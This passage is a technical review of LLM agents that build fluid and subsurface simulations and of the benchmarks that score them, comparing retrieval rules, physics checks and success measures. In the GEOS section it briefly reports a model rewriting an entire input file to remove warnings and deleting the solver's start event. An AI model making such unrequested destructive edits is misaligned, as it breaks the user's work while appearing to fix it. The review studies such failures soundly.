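This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The solver determines the compressibility (`simpleFoam` is incompressible and the other two are compressible), so only nine make sense. If the gas moves faster than sound, the flow has to be compressible, which leaves six. If the user also asks for the k–ε model, two remain, one with each compressible solver.

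Now suppose a tutorial must also demonstrate the combination. No tutorial pairs `rhoCentralFoam` with k–ε, and in Fan and colleagues' worked example none of the `sonicFoam` tutorials has settings for k–ε either, so no combination is left. An ordinary constraint solver would report that the problem has no solution, although both simulations are possible and only the examples are missing. The program must therefore drop one of its requirements, and much of PhyNiKCE's design concerns how to choose which one.

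### How PhyNiKCE selects its examples

Fan and colleagues at Hong Kong Polytechnic University published PhyNiKCE in February 2026. It keeps ChatCFD's general process, including the repair loop, but replaces its retrieval method. They criticise most earlier agents for retrieving material by similarity of wording. A language model processes a name such as `nutUSpaldingWallFunction` in fragments ("nut", "U", "Spalding"), and a similarity search can match those fragments regardless of what the boundary condition does. A search for homogeneous isotropic turbulence, idealised turbulence that is the same everywhere and in every direction, can return a cyclone case.

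PhyNiKCE searches by labels instead. A program converts the OpenFOAM tutorials into a uniform format and labels each one with its solver, its turbulence model and whether the flow is compressible. The knowledge base stores these labels with each tutorial's files, except for mesh-generation files and large arrays of starting values, which are specific to one shape. The program also extracts the required inputs of each boundary condition from OpenFOAM's source code, because the tutorials don't show every variant.

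When a request arrives, the language model identifies the solver and turbulence model, and the program infers the compressibility from the solver. One of five retrievers then selects material for each file or repair.

| Retriever | Used for | How it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading fallback | Physical properties and boundary conditions the agent has to infer | Finds the closest tutorials, dropping requirements in a fixed order |
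| All-model | Discretisation schemes in `fvSchemes` | Looks for a tutorial with both models, or else searches for each model separately and combines the results |
| Data-driven template | Linear solvers in `fvSolution` | Counts settings across tutorials and keeps the common ones |
| Multi-source | Boundary conditions of a known type | Adds the requirements from the source code to a tutorial example |
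| Heuristic keyword | Repairs other than boundary conditions and linear solvers | Takes the failing keyword from the log and fetches the smallest block that contains it |

The cascading fallback retriever looks for tutorials that contain the needed file and match as many labels as possible. It tries the following searches in order and stops at the first that finds anything:

1. the same solver and turbulence model
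2. the same solver
3. the same turbulence model and compressibility
4. the same turbulence model
5. the same compressibility
6. any tutorial with that file

The model receives at most three to five matches. Suppose it needs the file for ε in a `rhoCentralFoam` case. No tutorial combines that solver with k–ε, so the first search fails. If no `rhoCentralFoam` tutorial has an ε file, the second fails too, and the third looks for compressible k–ε cases that use other solvers. The search gives the solver priority over the turbulence model because the solver determines the main equations.

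Fan and colleagues call the compressibility constraint non-negotiable, but the fourth search drops it. The program runs that search only if no tutorial has both the right turbulence model and the right compressibility, so anything it finds must have the wrong compressibility. This is probably rare for the main files, since the second search succeeds whenever any tutorial for the solver contains the file. It could happen more often with unusual boundary conditions.

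Discretisation schemes need a different method because every equation in the case must have a scheme. A linear scheme may suit the turbulence terms of an incompressible flow but is likely to crash a compressible run, where shock waves produce sudden jumps. If no tutorial uses both the solver and the turbulence model, the all-model retriever finds schemes for each and gives both sets to the language model, which must combine them into one file.

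For linear solvers, the program calculates how often each setting occurs across the tutorials instead of choosing one tutorial, because individual tutorials contain their authors' peculiarities. The paper demonstrates this by combining `sonicFoam` with k–ε. The numbers below are the fractions of tutorials whose `fvSolution` file has an entry for each quantity.

| Entry | 83 k–ε tutorials | 4 `sonicFoam` tutorials | Merged value |
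|---|---|---|---|
| `p` (pressure) | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| `U` (velocity) | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| `k` (turbulent energy) | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |
| `epsilon` (its dissipation rate) | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |
| `rho` (density) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| `e` (internal energy) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The program takes the higher of the two fractions and discards entries at or below a threshold, 0.3 in this example. All six are above 0.3, so the new file covers both the turbulence model and the compressible solver. The program then copies each entry's most common block of settings whole, because a tolerance that works with one linear solver may not work with another.

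The merged file includes pressure settings only because of the k–ε tutorials. Although `sonicFoam` solves for pressure, only one of its four tutorials lists pressure by name, and that fraction, 0.25, is below the threshold. The other three presumably cover it under another name, such as a pattern that matches several fields. The merged file therefore takes its pressure settings from the k–ε group, which is almost entirely incompressible. A compressible solver's pressure equation has a different form and can need a different linear solver. A person who knew this would have chosen the rarer `sonicFoam` settings.

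### PhyNiKCE's test results

Because the knowledge base consists of tutorials, Fan and colleagues tested the system on two problems outside them. These were the NACA 0012 wing section at 10 and 15 degrees, and a de Laval nozzle, a duct that narrows and then widens to accelerate gas past the speed of sound. Varying the solver, turbulence model and flow conditions gave 13 set-ups. Each of the three main configurations of the system was run five or ten times on every set-up, for a total of 100 runs per configuration. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write files and diagnose errors, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash for simple edits.

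The baseline was a rebuilt ChatCFD that used the same Gemini models. The partial version added the new retrievers to write the first set of files, and the full version also used them to make repairs. A run counted as accurate if it produced physically valid results and matched the specifications in the source paper.

| Accurate runs | Baseline | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing section (50 runs) | 17 | 24 | 31 |
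| Nozzle (50 runs) | 9 | 16 | 20 |
| All (100 runs) | 26 | 40 | 51 |

One passage of the paper gives 41 per cent for the partial version, but the counts add up to 40. The rise from 26 to 51 is too large to attribute to chance. Better first files and better repairs both contributed to the gain. The share of runs that completed at least ten time steps or iterations, the paper's measure of execution, rose from 42 to 81 per cent.

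The improvement was uneven. With `simpleFoam` and Spalart–Allmaras, the combination used in the OpenFOAM documentation's wing case, the full version was accurate in 12 of 15 runs. With `rhoCentralFoam` and k–ε, the pair Fan and colleagues use to explain why the fallback search is necessary, each of the three configurations was accurate in 2 of 10 runs. Ten runs are too few to show that the search made no difference, but the test provides no evidence that it solved the problem it was designed for.

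The comparison also does not show how much of the gain comes from the rules. The baseline wrote its first files without retrieved examples, while the partial version received several for each file, so some of the improvement from 26 to 40 may come from having examples. Fan and colleagues tried a version with similarity search, which reached 5 per cent in 40 runs, but it used the search only for repairs. A fairer test of the rules would give another agent the same number of examples at the start, selected by similarity.

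Repair rounds fell from an average of 22.11 per case to 9.06, and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model processed fell from 181,200 to 151,200. PhyNiKCE used about twice as many tokens as the baseline to set up each case, but the reduction in tokens used for repairs more than offset the increase. The paper's analyses cover only accurate runs unless otherwise stated, so these averages probably exclude failed runs, including those that used all 30 permitted repair rounds.

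The 49 inaccurate runs of the full version fall into three groups. Ten finished but solved the wrong problem, for example with the wrong wind angle. Another 32 diverged or gave unphysical results after the point where the agent could still repair them. The other seven used up their repair rounds. If all 32 got through the first ten steps, then 51 + 10 + 32 = 93 runs should count as executed, but the paper reports 81. The figures agree only if 12 of the 32 stopped within the first ten steps. Either way, instability later in the run was the most common cause of failure, and better starting files didn't prevent it.

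Fan and colleagues also compared the errors that the agents fixed. In the baseline, 14.3 per cent of the fixed errors concerned linear solvers, compared with 45.5 per cent in the full version. They suggest that the full version gets past simple mistakes and reaches harder ones. That is plausible, but merged templates with unsuitable pressure settings could also have caused some of these errors, and the percentages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

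### Whether the rules enforce physical validity

PhyNiKCE enforces physical constraints less rigidly than its abstract claims. The program uses the rules to select examples and places them in a prompt that tells the model to follow them. The model then writes the file. None of the paper's four algorithms checks the finished file against the constraints before the solver starts, so a file that violates them can still reach the solver.

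Few of the rules are about physics. The closest are the requirements from the source code, such as the extra inputs for `totalPressure` in compressible flow, but these specify which inputs must be present, not which values are right. Elsewhere, the system treats a setting as valid because a tutorial with similar labels uses it, or because many tutorials do. Popular settings are a sensible starting point because they are likely to run, but a setting can be popular because it is stable and still be too inaccurate for a particular purpose.

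In one of the paper's repair examples, the scheme for ε fails and the keyword retriever returns five alternatives, four of which are first-order upwind. Fan and colleagues also quote a log entry in which the agent fixes an unstable velocity scheme by switching to a form of upwind. The switch probably does stabilise the run, but upwind schemes reduce its accuracy.

The program infers the compressibility label from the solver, so it can't use the label to detect a wrong solver. If the language model chose `simpleFoam` for the small supersonic wing, the program would label the flow incompressible and retrieve a consistent set of incompressible files. To catch this error, the program would need a rule that compares the speed in the request with the speed of sound.

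PhyNiKCE keeps a record that lets an engineer see which search produced an example and which tutorial it came from. Tracing this is much harder with a similarity search. The accuracy results also suggest that the selected examples help. But "rule-based retrieval" describes the method better than "enforcement", and PhyNiKCE only partly meets the test of limiting what the model proposes.

### Letting code write the physical set-up

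*Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) measures what happens when code replaces parts of the language model's output. The tests use GEOS, an open-source simulator for underground flow and rock mechanics, to simulate carbon dioxide (CO₂) storage in deep rock. Two test problems involve only flow. In one, a plume of CO₂ rises through rock containing salt water. In the other, one well injects CO₂ and another extracts fluid.

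Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the input files. Taverniers and colleagues compared four configurations, testing each one ten times on both problems, for a total of 80 attempts. They accepted an attempt only if the simulation finished, passed checks on its physics and matched the request. Each row of the table adds one component to the configuration in the row above.

| Configuration | Valid file structure | Accepted simulation |
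|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| + documentation, examples and instructions | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| + automatic correction of the file's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| + automatic calculation of the physical set-up | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With documentation and examples, every file had a valid structure, but every simulation failed. In all ten plume attempts that lacked only the last component, the starting pressure and temperature differed from the requested values. In nine of the ten two-well attempts, the well pressures didn't have the requested relation to the pressure in the surrounding rock.

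These are calculation errors. The pressure at a given depth depends on the weight of the salt water above, and the water's density depends on pressure and temperature. The language model estimated the resulting values, whereas the added code calculates them with the simulator's own fluid model. The language model still reads the request and extracts the quantities the calculation needs.

The structural corrections also mattered, although they appear useless in the table. In a separate test, Taverniers and colleagues reran 20 saved files with the physical calculation switched on. They accepted 9 files without the corrections and all 20 with them. A typical correction added a pressure calculation for a region of rock, which the code needed before it could set the well pressures.

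This is strong evidence that a valid file and good examples aren't enough for these problems. It is weaker evidence of how reliable the system would be on a new one, because Taverniers and colleagues developed their rules with the same two problems they tested. A perfect score on those problems mainly confirms that the code handles the situations its developers prepared it for. They acknowledge that a proper test would use problems held back until the rules were final.

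They also applied the idea to OpenFOAM, without the rest of their system. The most demanding case involved heat moving between five connected regions of fluid and solid, and required 56 consistent files. Even with a complete working example in its prompt, the language model produced only about 43 files, and none of five attempts ran. When code generated the missing files from templates, all five ran and passed the checks. Code helped less in a dam-break case, where it raised the pass rate from 10 per cent with only written instructions to 50 per cent for laminar flow and 60 per cent for turbulent flow. With complete templates alone, all ten cases passed.

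Rules can also restrict repairs. During development, the model once rewrote a whole input file to get rid of some warnings and deleted the event that started the solver, so the simulator exited without taking a time step. Taverniers and colleagues now require the model to name the exact setting or block to change when it repairs a user-supplied file. Code then applies the edit to a copy and checks it before accepting it. In tests with three deliberate defects, the model fixed each one with a single edit. The developers had chosen defects that the repair system could already handle, so the result doesn't show how often it would succeed with others.

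### What a rule fails to catch

A program applies a rule reliably, but only to the quantity that the rule mentions. In one of the Stanford group's early tests, the request was to inject 2 kilograms of CO₂ per second for 1,460 days and then stop. The model wrote files that set the rate to 5 or 10 kilograms per second and never stopped the injection. The simulation still passed a check on conservation of mass, because the amount stored in the rock matched the amount injected. The developers had to add another rule that compares the injection schedule with the request.

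In another test, they put seven defects into a working input file, one at a time, with the usual pre-run checks switched off. Four made the simulator stop at the start, and the checks on the results caught a fifth. The other two went undetected. One gave the sealing layer of rock the permeability of the storage layer, so it would no longer seal. That value is reasonable for rock in general and wrong only for that layer. The other gave the solid rock a negative density, which was missed because the density check covers only the fluid. In the complete system, an earlier check rejects this error.

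Taverniers and colleagues tested whether a second language model could find mistakes that no rule covers, using 12 pairs of files. One file in each pair was correct, and the other contradicted a requirement that their rules didn't check. The model found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only one of the 12 correct files and sent the other 11 to a person. Such a reviewer could help an expert who has time to look at every case, but it is of little use for running simulations unattended, and the group left it out of their main system.

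### Keeping the language model out of the decisions

GURU, a system from the Los Angeles company MSBAI, gives the language model a much smaller role. According to *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), the language model translates the user's request into records with explicit units and limits and makes no important engineering decisions. Smaller models, trained on earlier simulations, suggest settings for the mesh and the solver. A rules engine then checks each important action and can block it, switch to a fallback or ask a person.

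Where several rules interact, the engine uses a satisfiability-modulo-theories solver, a program that determines whether a combination of logical and arithmetical statements can be true at once. It could handle a rule such as "either the speed is below 0.3 times the speed of sound or the solver is compressible", which would catch the small fast wing. The CFD rules that Grosvenor and colleagues mention are more basic and cover the units and ranges of the flight conditions and the quality of the mesh before a run. Of the systems here, GURU comes closest to real constraint solving, and it applies its rules to the learned models' outputs rather than their inputs.

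The evidence for the rules is weaker than the headline result suggests. On aircraft shapes the system had not seen before, the share of simulations that converged rose from 0.75 per cent to 74 per cent. More than half of that gain came from a new mesh generator, which raised the share to 39 per cent with randomly chosen settings. Settings chosen with the learned models accounted for the rest. The final figure comes from 100 cases with one attempt each, and MSBAI didn't record how many different shapes they included.

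An older experiment on 312 aircraft surfaces tested the effect of the rules themselves on boundary-layer capture, the share of the aircraft's surface where the mesh has at least eight layers of cells and the first is thin enough to resolve the slow air next to the skin. The full system achieved 98 per cent. Removing the rules lowered the figure by 13 points, less than the drops of 18 and 23 points from separately removing two of the learned components. The company has since replaced the mesh generator and hasn't repeated the experiment.

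*Autonomy for DOE Simulations*, a case study from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) in the United States, describes the same earlier work. MSBAI trained the system on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer. Boundary-layer capture rose from 8 to 98 per cent, and mesh failures fell from 88 to 2 per cent. ALCF attributes these gains to combining learned agents, symbolic constraints and learned descriptions of the shapes. The figures show large improvements in preparing a mesh, but they don't measure the accuracy of the computed flow.

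Grosvenor and colleagues go further and say that "validated physics" makes the final decision. In the CFD application, this means that the flow solver SU2 determines whether a run converges and separate code checks the mesh. This arrangement catches errors. For example, one simulation diverged after a learned model had given the case a 90 per cent chance of success. But the check is narrower than "validated physics" suggests, because SU2 can also converge when the case describes the wrong flow or uses an unsuitable turbulence model.

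GURU's language models do more when they operate ParaView to display results. MSBAI tested an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on 50 tasks with three attempts each. When the prompt contained only the goal, the model passed none of the 150 attempts. Adding facts from a database compiled from manuals and tutorials raised that to 37. When the prompt included a full description of the program's state and commands, the model passed 82 attempts without the database and 93 with it. Retrieved knowledge evidently helps most when the model has little other information. This may partly explain PhyNiKCE's first gain, since its baseline began without examples.

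Someone has to write at least some of the rules for each of these systems. PhyNiKCE extracts most of its rules automatically, but they have the same gaps as the tutorials, which contain few compressible cases. The GEOS rules are much more specific, and Taverniers and colleagues say that new physics or a new kind of request requires new ones. The old expert systems had the same difficulty. Language models have made the programming less work. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex helped write the GEOS routines and checks under the lead author's direction and review, but someone who understands underground flow still had to decide what the rules should require.

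## What counts as success in tests of simulation agents

Published success rates for simulation agents run from 0 to 100 per cent. Better language models and easier cases explain some of that spread, but much of it comes from what each test counts as success. Developers use at least six measures.

| Measure | What the test checks | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First steps | The solver gets through a few time steps | The run can become unstable later |
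| Full run | The solver reaches the end without an error | The case can describe a different problem |
| Matching files | The input files resemble those of a reference case | A single wrong number barely changes the text |
| Matching fields | Velocity, pressure and so on are close to a reference run | The reference run can be inaccurate |
| Physical checks | Conditions, or quantities such as drag, fall within set limits | Anything outside the limits' scope |
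| Recomputable results | An independent program can get the reported numbers from the raw output | The simulation that produced the output can be wrong |

PhyNiKCE's developers used the first measure, counting a simulation as executed if it ran for ten time steps. Most other developers have used the second, often calling it simply "success rate".

### FoamBench, and why one agent scored both 88 and 34 per cent

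In September 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that Foam-Agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 88.2 per cent of 110 cases, counting every run that finished as a success. In the same month, *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reported a success rate of 34 per cent for the same agent, model and cases. It counted only runs that finished and also produced roughly the same flow as a reference simulation.

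CFDLLMBench is a set of three tests. The first has 90 graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, answered 92 per cent correctly. In the second, the model writes Python programs to solve 24 flow problems, and the best score was 14 per cent. The third, FoamBench, requires the model to produce complete OpenFOAM cases. Its 110 basic cases are variations on 11 OpenFOAM tutorials, with different boundary conditions and other values. Experts wrote its 16 advanced cases, some of which need a mesh around a new shape, such as a pair of square obstacles.

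Each FoamBench request names the solver and gives the boundary conditions, the fluid's properties and the time step. Few real users would supply all of this. FoamBench therefore mostly tests whether an agent can set up a simulation that an expert has already specified, and much less whether it can decide what to simulate.

A program compares the finished case with the reference in four ways. It checks whether the solver ran, how closely the folders match, how closely the text of the files matches, and how far the computed flow differs from the reference flow. For the last of these, it calculates a normalised mean squared error:

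NMSE = 100% × Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σyᵢ²

Here yᵢ is the reference value at point i and ŷᵢ is the agent's value. An error of up to 10 per cent earns one point, an error between 10 and 30 per cent earns half a point, and anything larger earns nothing. A case is a success only if it ran and earned the full point. Foam-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had these scores:

| | 110 basic cases | 16 advanced cases |
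|---|---|---|
| Solver ran | 83.6% | 62.5% |
| Similarity of folders (0 to 1) | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Similarity of file text (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Success | 33.6% | 25.0% |

The 88.2 per cent belongs in the first row. Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues (2025) call the same figure an "execution success rate" in another version of *Foam-Agent*, and give 59.1 per cent for GPT-4o. The difference between 88.2 and 83.6 per cent is only five cases, and may come from chance or from different versions of the agent. The gap between finishing a run and matching the reference is larger. On the basic cases, 92 runs finished and 37 matched. On the advanced cases, ten finished and four matched.

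Somasekharan and colleagues also ran the basic cases with Foam-Agent's repair loop switched off. Turning the loop on raised the number of finished runs from 41 to 92, but matches rose only from 22 to 37. Most of the additional finished runs evidently had the wrong flow. This is to be expected, because the loop stops as soon as the solver runs without an error.

Similarity to the reference files is a poor predictor of whether a case succeeds. On the basic cases, MetaOpenFOAM scored 0.76 for similarity and Foam-Agent scored 0.78 with the same language model, but only 14 per cent of MetaOpenFOAM's cases succeeded. Without its repair loop, MetaOpenFOAM still scored 0.73 but succeeded in only one of 110 cases. OpenFOAM files consist largely of standard text, so the few numbers that define the problem have little effect on the similarity score.

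Comparing the computed fields is much better, though the 10 per cent limit is looser than it sounds because the formula squares the errors. If the agent's velocities are 30 per cent too high everywhere, the NMSE is 0.3², or 9 per cent, and the case passes. A good solution can also fail. For example, the wake behind a cylinder often swings from side to side, and an agent may get the size and frequency of the swing right but be half a cycle out of step with the reference at the moment of comparison.

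A match also shows only that the agent reproduced the reference run, including its numerical errors. Somasekharan and colleagues check that the error in the Python programs shrinks with a finer mesh and shorter time steps, but FoamBench has no such check.

### Later scores on the same cases

FlamePilot, the combustion agent, attempted the 16 advanced cases in January 2026. All 16 ran and seven matched the reference, a success rate of 43.8 per cent. Foam-Agent matched four. The paper does not name the language model. Xiao and colleagues checked the failures by hand and judged the flows physically plausible. They attribute the mismatches to small differences in the mesh, boundary placement and convergence criteria, and say that some of FlamePilot's meshes were better than the reference meshes. They were judging their own system, but their explanation is reasonable for a point-by-point comparison.

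The ranking of the two agents depends on the 10 per cent limit. If each case was run once, the published averages imply that Foam-Agent had five cases with errors between 10 and 30 per cent, while FlamePilot had one. With a limit of 30 per cent, Foam-Agent would have nine matches and FlamePilot eight. A difference of one case in 16 means very little, but FlamePilot's lead at the 10 per cent limit also means very little because it disappears when the limit is raised to 30 per cent.

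The highest scores on the basic cases come from general coding agents. Shi and Zhang (2026) tested four of them in mid-2026, without adding specialised roles or a retrieval system, in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (CAE stands for computer-aided engineering). They counted a case as passed only if its fields matched the reference. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 passed 106 of the 110 cases (96.4 per cent), Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 102, CodeWhale with DeepSeek V4 passed 98, and OpenCode with Qwen3.5-Plus passed 85.

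Shi and Zhang compare their 96.4 per cent with Foam-Agent's 88.2 per cent, but the Foam-Agent figure counts finished runs. The comparable figure is 34 per cent, so the improvement is far larger than the one in their table. Much of it probably comes from the language model, since Foam-Agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, and Shi and Zhang acknowledge that they did not rerun it with a newer model. They also ran each configuration only once. The two tests may also apply slightly different rules, because Shi and Zhang describe limits set case by case, whereas Somasekharan and colleagues use 10 per cent throughout.

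Shi and Zhang also varied how many OpenFOAM commands the agent with Opus 4.6 could run. It passed 79 cases with two commands, enough to build a mesh and start the solver, and 106 with ten. They credit repair for the gain, but repair accounts for only part of it, because some of these cases need extra commands anyway, for instance to set up the initial fields. Telling the agent to reflect on its files before running them made no difference to the score.

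Their results on other tests also show how much the measure matters. Each of the four agents passed all 13 cases in MetaOpenFOAM's second test set, which counts a case as passed if it runs to convergence. FEABench requires an answer within 10 per cent of a known value, and the best two agents, with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, passed only five of 15 cases. FEABench also uses a commercial package, COMSOL, which may be harder for the models than OpenFOAM, so the stricter measure may not fully explain the lower scores.

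### How much the tutorials give away

FoamBench's basic cases have the same weakness as the tests of OpenFOAMGPT. They come from the tutorials that most agents, including Foam-Agent, search before writing a case, so an agent can often retrieve the case that the test's designers started from and only has to work out what they changed.

Shi and Zhang measured how much tutorials help the coding agent. With Opus 4.6, it passed 89 of the basic cases without tutorials, 102 when it could choose whether to open them, and 106 when it had to read the relevant one first. The tutorials may have helped even when the agent had no access to them, because they have been public for years and the language model has very likely seen them in training.

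The advanced cases were supposed to avoid this problem. Somasekharan and colleagues describe them as unlike the tutorials, but in February 2026 Xiao and colleagues classed nine of the 16 as close variants of tutorials, most of which an agent could solve by copying a tutorial and making a few edits. Their results support this classification. With its default instructions, a coding agent using MiniMax-M2.1 finished four of the nine. When told to start from a tutorial, it finished all nine, and seven matched the reference to within 10 per cent. The other seven advanced cases involve flow past obstacles and need a new mesh, so they are probably a better test of whether an agent can handle something unfamiliar.

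The scores reflect a useful skill, since engineers also start from tutorials and have to adapt them correctly. Shi and Zhang list "over-trusting the tutorial" among their agents' failures in adapting cases, meaning that the agent kept every setting and missed conditions that the request implied. But a high score on variations of known cases is weak evidence that an agent can simulate a flow for which no tutorial exists. PhyNiKCE's developers tested two problems outside their tutorial library, and even the full version was accurate in only about half of its runs.

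The 110 basic cases also provide less evidence than 110 independent tests would. An agent can pass or fail every variation of a tutorial depending on whether it understands that tutorial, so the cases are closer to 11 independent tests.

### Checking the quantities an engineer wants

ChatCFD's developers judged the flow differently, by checking whether each case had the right conditions and physical models and whether the main features of the flow appeared. The 2026 version of *ChatCFD* covers 205 cases from the tutorials and the OpenFOAM wiki and 110 altered ones. According to *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, 82.1 per cent of the cases ran and the overall score for physical fidelity was 68.1 per cent. ChatCFD's standard set-up pairs DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1.

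ChatCFD's 14-point gap is much smaller than Foam-Agent's 50-point gap on the basic FoamBench cases. ChatCFD may be right more often, or its checks may be easier to pass. These figures can't show which explanation is correct because the cases, models and checks all differ.

In November 2026, Yin and colleagues tested four systems on the same cases, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They rescored all 126 FoamBench cases and added ExtFoamBench, a harder set of 100 tasks in ten families, including a wing section, a car, a rising bubble, a supersonic jet and a stirred reactor. Each family has one basic task and nine variants, which may change the geometry, the physics, the numerical settings or the sequence of runs.

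Yin and colleagues judge each task in three separate ways:

- **Execution:** every required program finished, and the simulation reached the requested end.
- **Numerical soundness:** the mesh passes OpenFOAM's checks, the fields contain no impossible values such as negative temperatures, and the residuals have settled.
- **Quantities of interest:** the numbers that the user wants are close enough to a reference simulation. For the basic wing task, for example, drag must be within 5 per cent, with a small fixed allowance for values near zero.

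They accept a task only if it passes all three. If the evidence for a required check is missing, the task fails. On FoamBench, the counts were as follows.

| System, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Finished | Numerically sound | Right quantities | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 36 | 29 | 7 | 6 |
| Foam-Agent | 75 | 46 | 5 | 5 |
| ChatCFD | 44 | 41 | 21 | 21 |
| EasyFoam | 123 | 94 | 55 | 52 |

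Foam-Agent finished many more runs than ChatCFD, but ChatCFD had four times as many runs accepted. Ranking the two by finished runs would have put them in the wrong order, and so would ranking them by numerical checks. Foam-Agent had 46 runs that passed the numerical checks, but only five gave the right quantities. Settled residuals and a valid mesh are therefore not enough to show that the answer is right.

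On ExtFoamBench, EasyFoam finished 72 of the 100 tasks, and 62 were numerically sound, but Yin and colleagues accepted only six. The other three systems each finished between eight and 27 tasks, and none were accepted. In most of EasyFoam's sound but rejected tasks, the agent extracted the requested quantities, but at least one was too far from the reference.

The comparison probably favours EasyFoam, which is Yin and colleagues' own system. They had to adapt the other three systems to OpenFOAM version 13, which those systems were not built for. They also gave ChatCFD half an hour per task and three rounds of repair, while EasyFoam had two hours. ChatCFD had sometimes needed about 20 rounds in its developers' own tests. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of what the older systems can do at their best.

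The low acceptance rates are harder to dismiss, because EasyFoam had none of these disadvantages. When Yin and colleagues doubled all the adjustable limits, EasyFoam's accepted tasks rose from 52 to 62 on FoamBench and from six to nine on ExtFoamBench. They also took one task from each ExtFoamBench family and deliberately changed a physical condition, for instance by tilting the wing 5 degrees. The checks rejected all ten altered simulations and accepted all the repeats of the originals. Because the references are also simulations, acceptance means agreement with another calculation, not with an experiment.

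Yin and colleagues tested EasyFoam with parts removed on a subset of 63 FoamBench tasks. Without repair, it finished 51 tasks and had 31 accepted. With repair, it finished all 63 and had 35 accepted. As with Foam-Agent, repair helped far more with finishing than with getting the right answer, even though EasyFoam's repairs can also respond to failed numerical checks. Removing the written CFD skills from the version without repair lowered the number of accepted tasks from 31 to 23 but the number finished only from 51 to 49, so knowledge of CFD evidently matters more for getting the right answer than for finishing.

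A test also needs to define when a run is finished. In one steady flow through a bend, the solver stopped normally after 145 iterations because a rule copied from the tutorial ended the run once the residuals were small enough. The request had specified 500 iterations, with output every 100. A test that checks only for errors would pass this run, but Yin and colleagues counted it as a failure. Requiring the full run makes sense for a flow that changes with time, where stopping early loses part of the answer. For a steady flow that has really converged, the missing iterations might have changed very little.

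### Numbers that someone else can recompute

An engineer who receives a wind speed from an agent may want to know which run it came from and how the agent calculated it. Qu, Zhang and colleagues built UrbanWind-AgentBench, published in November 2026, to address this problem. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* defines a result as usable if an independent program can recompute the reported numbers from the raw solver output.

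The benchmark has 200 tasks, with 367 cases in total. The tasks range from cleaning up building outlines to comparing ventilation designs, and 79 of them involve more than one case. In one, the agent simulates the same city block with three different surface roughnesses and reports how strongly the wind depends on the roughness. If the agent changes the inlet speed in one of the three simulations, the comparison is invalid, although each simulation may be fine by itself. Each task therefore has a task contract that lists what the agent may vary, what it must keep fixed, the numerical limits and the files to deliver.

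Scoring has two parts. Up to 60 points are for structure:

| Structural item | Points |
|---|---|
| All required files are present | 15 |
| A program can read them | 10 |
| A record links commands, logs and output | 15 |
| Raw solver output is included | 10 |
| Reported numbers point to raw files | 5 |
| A note gives the conclusion, evidence and limits | 5 |

The other 40 points are for the numerical results, and each task has its own rules for awarding them. In one inlet task, the agent earns 12 points for sound raw data, 8 for reporting arrays that agree with that data, 5 for a main result that the scorer can recompute, and 15 for agreement with a hidden reference.

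Qu and colleagues tested only the 30 tasks for which they had references. Thirteen concern the wind profile at the inlet and other boundary conditions, 16 are flow simulations around buildings, and one is a meshing task. They compared two agents, both using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and limited to 150 steps. The base agent runs commands in a simple loop and stops when it declares the work complete. WindPilot adds a harness that checks the files first and sends problems back to the model.

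| 30 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Base agent | WindPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 62.5 | 72.5 |
| Tasks with numerical credit | 6 | 17 |
| Tasks with at least 80 points | 3 | 10 |
| Tasks with 100 points | 0 | 3 |
| Mean number of steps | 130.4 | 104.9 |

The base agent scored at least 60 points on 28 of the 30 tasks, and exactly 60 on 22 of them. In most cases, then, it delivered a full set of files with an orderly record, but the scorer couldn't confirm any of the numbers.

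Task 068 shows how this can happen. The agent has to convert wind velocities and related quantities between compass directions and the solver's axes, then run the case to check the inlet. The solver records the velocity at 52 points and 20 output times. Velocity has three components, so the raw data form an array of 20 × 52 × 3, or 3,120 numbers. At step 91, WindPilot's checks found that the agent's file had lost the time axis and held an array of only 52 × 3, or 156 numbers.

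The velocity file had lost its time axis, so a reader can't tell whether its values are averages or come from a single moment, and no program can use them to recompute a result that depends on time. The file still looks normal, because it has a velocity for every point and the values may all be reasonable. The turbulence data had also lost their time axis, and the record of commands was unreadable. In all, nine checks failed.

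WindPilot's message gave the two array shapes, which showed what was missing. The model exported the arrays again from the existing raw data, without running another simulation, and by step 99 all nine checks passed. After further corrections to the records, the run scored 90. The base agent used all 150 steps on the same task and scored 30, with inconsistent case names and missing solver output.

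Giving the model the requirements was not enough to raise its average score. Qu and colleagues tested a version with an isolated workspace and prompts stating the task contract, but no checks. On the 28 tasks with scores for both, it averaged 62.3 points and the base agent averaged 62.6. The mean rose to 70.5 only when they added the checks, a language-model review and tighter control of running time. This is consistent with the carbon-storage tests in the previous section, where instructions and examples alone were not enough either.

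A result counts as "usable" if it earns any numerical credit, and an agent can earn some without agreeing with the reference. Task 094 compares air exchange in a city under three heating conditions. WindPilot's language-model reviewer flagged a mismatch between the heat flux at the ground and the task contract, and the agent reran all three cases. Its final score was 85, which included 25 of the 40 numerical points for raw data, arrays and recomputation, but apparently none for agreement with the reference. An engineer could trace the reported numbers to their source, but the numbers were probably wrong by the test's own standard.

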